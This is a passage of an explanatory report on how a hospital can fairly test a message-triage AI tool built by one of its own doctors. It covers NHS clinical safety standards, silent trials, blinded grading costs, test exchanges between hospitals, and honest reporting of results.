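Kim and colleagues found similar overlaps when they tried the framework on two real systems, a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. At the agency, three of the seven people they interviewed were designers, developers and deployers at once.

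The interviews uncovered problems that an accuracy test would miss. The firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and it hadn't properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use it. But Kim and colleagues didn't interview anyone from the affected communities. They also didn't collect either system's data, performance records or documentation, so the pilots can't show whether the framework would catch an inflated accuracy figure.

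Kim and colleagues consulted six outside experts, one of whom couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment. The researchers say qualified insiders can use the framework too. The hospital can fill in the testing column with names and replace the doctor wherever her name appears.

### Separate duties for makers and users in England

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains the two NHS safety standards for health software, which separate the maker's duties from those of the organisation using it. Under DCB0129, the maker must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, the hospital or practice that introduces the software must assess and manage the risks of using it there.

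A hospital that builds its own tool seems to have both the maker's and the user's duties. Doing both assessments is still worthwhile because they cover different dangers. As the maker, the hospital should ask what happens when the tool misses a message or the supplier changes the model. As the user, it should ask who reads flagged messages at lunchtime, and whether nurses will stop reading unflagged messages carefully. It would be sensible to have a different clinical safety officer lead each assessment, so that the second officer can challenge the first.

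The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. NHS bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than having to comply. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow compliance to be made compulsory, including for technology suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions to use these powers. Its focus groups named AI governance as one of the main gaps. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, the official entry for DCB0160, gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of a consultation on revising both standards.

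### A minimum protocol

Most hospitals should be able to follow the protocol below. The doctor can advise at every step, but she doesn't carry out any step after the second.

1. The committee chair writes down the criterion and lodges it with the research office, which records the date. It covers the intended use, the meaning of "urgent", the pass mark, the dates of the test and what the hospital will do if the tool fails.
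2. The doctor hands over a frozen version of the tool. The IT department starts a log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and the doctor adds the results of her earlier versions.
3. The committee names one person who can stop the tool without asking the doctor or her department head. In England, this could be a clinical safety officer. The committee decides in advance what should trigger a stop, such as one missed emergency that nobody else caught in time.
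4. The IT department runs a silent trial for three months. The tool processes every new message, but its answers go into a file that the doctor and the nurses can't open. Nurses handle the messages as usual.
5. A records clerk outside the project draws the messages for grading.
6. Two doctors from another clinic grade them separately, without seeing the tool's answers, and a third settles disagreements. An analyst in the quality department then compares the grades with the tool's answers and reports to the committee.
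7. Another hospital draws and grades a test set from its own messages and runs the doctor's tool on it. In return, the doctor's hospital does the same for one of the other hospital's tools.

### What a silent trial can show

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) consider the shortage of local evidence on AI's performance, equity and safety a major gap, and discuss silent trials in that context. A silent trial tests the tool on the messages that actually arrive, so nobody can leave out those that are unfinished or missing photographs. Silent trials can also reveal problems such as missing inputs, delays and an unmanageable number of alerts, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*.

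A test with the tool's flags hidden can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the flags. It also can't show whether nurses would later rely on the tool so much that they read unflagged messages less carefully. The hospital would need a further study with the flags visible to find out.

A silent trial also needs enough patients and some technical help. *The silent trial*, a paper about a tool that reads kidney ultrasounds, recommends having a clinical expert who can secure funding and advocate for the tool's adoption. A project may well need such an advocate, but that person shouldn't evaluate the results.

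The kidney researchers counted a blockage as real if the patient had surgery, although they acknowledged that this depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. The clinic would have the same problem if it counted a message as urgent whenever a nurse called back the same day. If the tool and the nurse both missed a blood clot, the tool's answer would be counted as correct.

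Hospitals may need approval for a silent trial. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an American ethics board has to decide whether the system is a medical device, and further requirements apply if it is. The hospital also needs a rule that a grader who finds an urgent, unanswered message should contact the clinic at once, even if this reveals something about the results. Grading should therefore start within days, not at the end of the three months.

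### Making the grading affordable

Grading is probably the most expensive step. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, researchers paid ten clinicians $1,000 each to review 80 patient visits, or $12.50 per visit. The reviewers did not know whether a model or a clinician had suggested the diagnoses and orders.

Suppose 3,000 messages arrive during the silent trial. A grader who spends two minutes on each, with the patient's chart open, would need 100 hours to read them all. The clerk can reduce this by selecting only the messages that the tool or a nurse flagged as urgent, plus a random sample of the rest. If the tool flagged 200 messages and the nurses flagged 100, with 60 in common, there are 240 flagged messages to grade. The clerk shuffles them in with the random sample so that the graders can't tell why any message was selected.

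Suppose the graders find that 60 of the 240 messages were urgent and the tool caught 54 of them, or 90%. They find no urgent messages in the random sample. How reassuring this is depends on the sample's size, because the tool and the nurses may both have missed the same emergencies:

| Random sample from the other 2,760 messages | Urgent messages that could remain unfound | Lowest sensitivity if they exist |
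|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 82% |
| All 2,760 | 0 | 90% |

The middle column gives the largest number for which there is at least a 5% chance that none would appear in the sample. The last column doesn't account for chance variation in the 60 messages the graders did find.

A sample of 300 is too small to rely on. With a sample of 1,000, each grader reads 1,240 messages, which takes about 41 hours. At $12.50 a message, two graders would cost $31,000, though the cost may be lower because reading a message should take less time than reviewing a whole visit. If the hospital can't afford that, the second grader could read a random 250 messages. This would show how often the graders disagree but would correct only the mistakes in those 250.

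Blinding is easier for this tool than for many others because the doctor's graders see only patients' messages, which contain no model-written text to recognise. If the tool drafted replies, hiding their source would be much harder. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies of medical language models, warns that the style of a text can reveal that a model wrote it, and suggests asking graders afterwards whether they could tell.

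### Exchanging tests with another hospital

The exchange works like a small closed test platform. Each hospital keeps its own messages and receives only the other's tool, though it still needs a contract with the language model's supplier.

The result may show that the tool depends on local habits, such as abbreviations the doctor's patients have picked up from the clinic's letters. Exchanging graders would be more useful for measuring the miss rate in her own clinic. Clinicians from each hospital would label the other's messages under a confidentiality agreement.

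Two hospitals that test each other's tools may be too lenient with each other. To discourage this, both should register their criteria before testing starts, and neither should learn how its own tool performed until both tests are finished.

### Which steps matter most?

A hospital that can't manage the whole protocol should start with the steps that remove the most bias for the least work. The table lists the steps in rough order, with evidence from earlier sections. The effort estimates are guesses for a medium-sized clinic.

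| Step | Effort | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague draws the cases | An afternoon | Changing the selection rule moved image classifiers' accuracy by about 14 points |
| The committee lodges the criterion first | A few hours | Choosing the cutoff afterwards inflated a questionnaire's sensitivity by 6.4 points in samples of 100 |
| IT logs every run | Minutes per run | An inadequate tool has a 45% chance of passing at least one of ten tests |
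| Two blinded graders | About 40 hours each | In clinical trials, unblinded assessors made treatments look better on subjective outcomes |
| Silent trial | Three months, mostly waiting | It tests the tool on real incoming messages, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| Exchange with another hospital | Weeks of agreements, plus grading | One sepsis model's area under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals |

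The order of these steps is a judgement, because no study has compared them on the same tool, and the figures come from different fields and measure different things. Putting the first three at the top seems reasonable because together they take about a day, though the order within those three matters less.

Blinded grading ranks fourth only because it takes so much time, and it could easily deserve a higher place. In the earlier example, a grader who shared half of the tool's blind spots inflated its measured sensitivity by about as much as the selection error did.

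The table doesn't include a person with the power to stop the tool, because having one doesn't make the test less biased. The hospital still needs one, since even a good test can miss a danger.

A doctor who practises alone has no clerk or colleagues outside the project, so she should first arrange an exchange with another practice. That practice could draw and grade her messages while she does the same for theirs.

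### What the doctor may honestly claim

If the doctor did everything herself, she can report that her tool caught 18 of the 20 messages she chose and judged urgent. This is enough to justify asking for a silent trial, but it doesn't show how often the tool will miss urgent messages in the clinic.

If her hospital followed the first six steps, with the figures above and a random sample of 1,000, she could attach a statement like this to every report of the result:

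> I built this tool and will use it with my own patients. My hospital paid for the test. The committee set the pass mark before the test began. The tool ran silently on all 3,000 messages that adult patients sent to the clinic between 1 March and 31 May. A records clerk selected 1,240 for grading. Two doctors from another clinic at this hospital graded them without seeing the tool's answers. They found 60 urgent messages, and the tool had flagged 54 of them (90%, 95% interval 80% to 95%). It also flagged 146 messages that were not urgent. The ungraded messages could include about six more urgent ones that it missed. One earlier version failed a test in November. Nobody outside the hospital has checked these results. They don't show that the tool makes patients safer, or how it would perform elsewhere or with a different language model.

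She should also state any payment or free service from the supplier, and the supplier's part in writing the report. She shouldn't call the tool "independently validated", because her colleagues work for the hospital that wants to use it.

In the statement, the doctor should also mention anything the graders couldn't see, such as patients' charts. Kim and colleagues have a separate grade, "inadequate access", for systems that an assessor couldn't examine properly, so that missing evidence doesn't count as a pass.

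### Which uses should wait for an outside check?

The hospital should ask whether somebody would notice a mistake in time. If nurses still read every message the same day and the tool only changes the order, they can catch most of the urgent messages it misses. In that case, the hospital could reasonably start using the tool based on its own test. A missed urgent message may still wait longer than it does now, because flagged messages move ahead of it. The committee should therefore set a maximum wait for unflagged messages.

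The hospital should wait for an outside check before it lets nurses stop reading unflagged messages, or lets the tool close messages or answer patients by itself, because nobody would then be able to catch a miss. It should also wait before letting a tool set drug doses without a clinician checking them, and before giving or selling any tool to others, who can't rely on the doctor to notice its mistakes. For screening programmes, Health Education England notes that the UK's national committee already requires validation on outside data, though the developer may run it.

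Hospitals should test a tool even if it looks administrative. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were less likely to locally evaluate models they used for billing than models they used to predict inpatients' risks. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly saw administrative tools as less risky. A tool that sorts an inbox could easily be mistaken for office software, even though a patient with a blood clot may be waiting for a reply.
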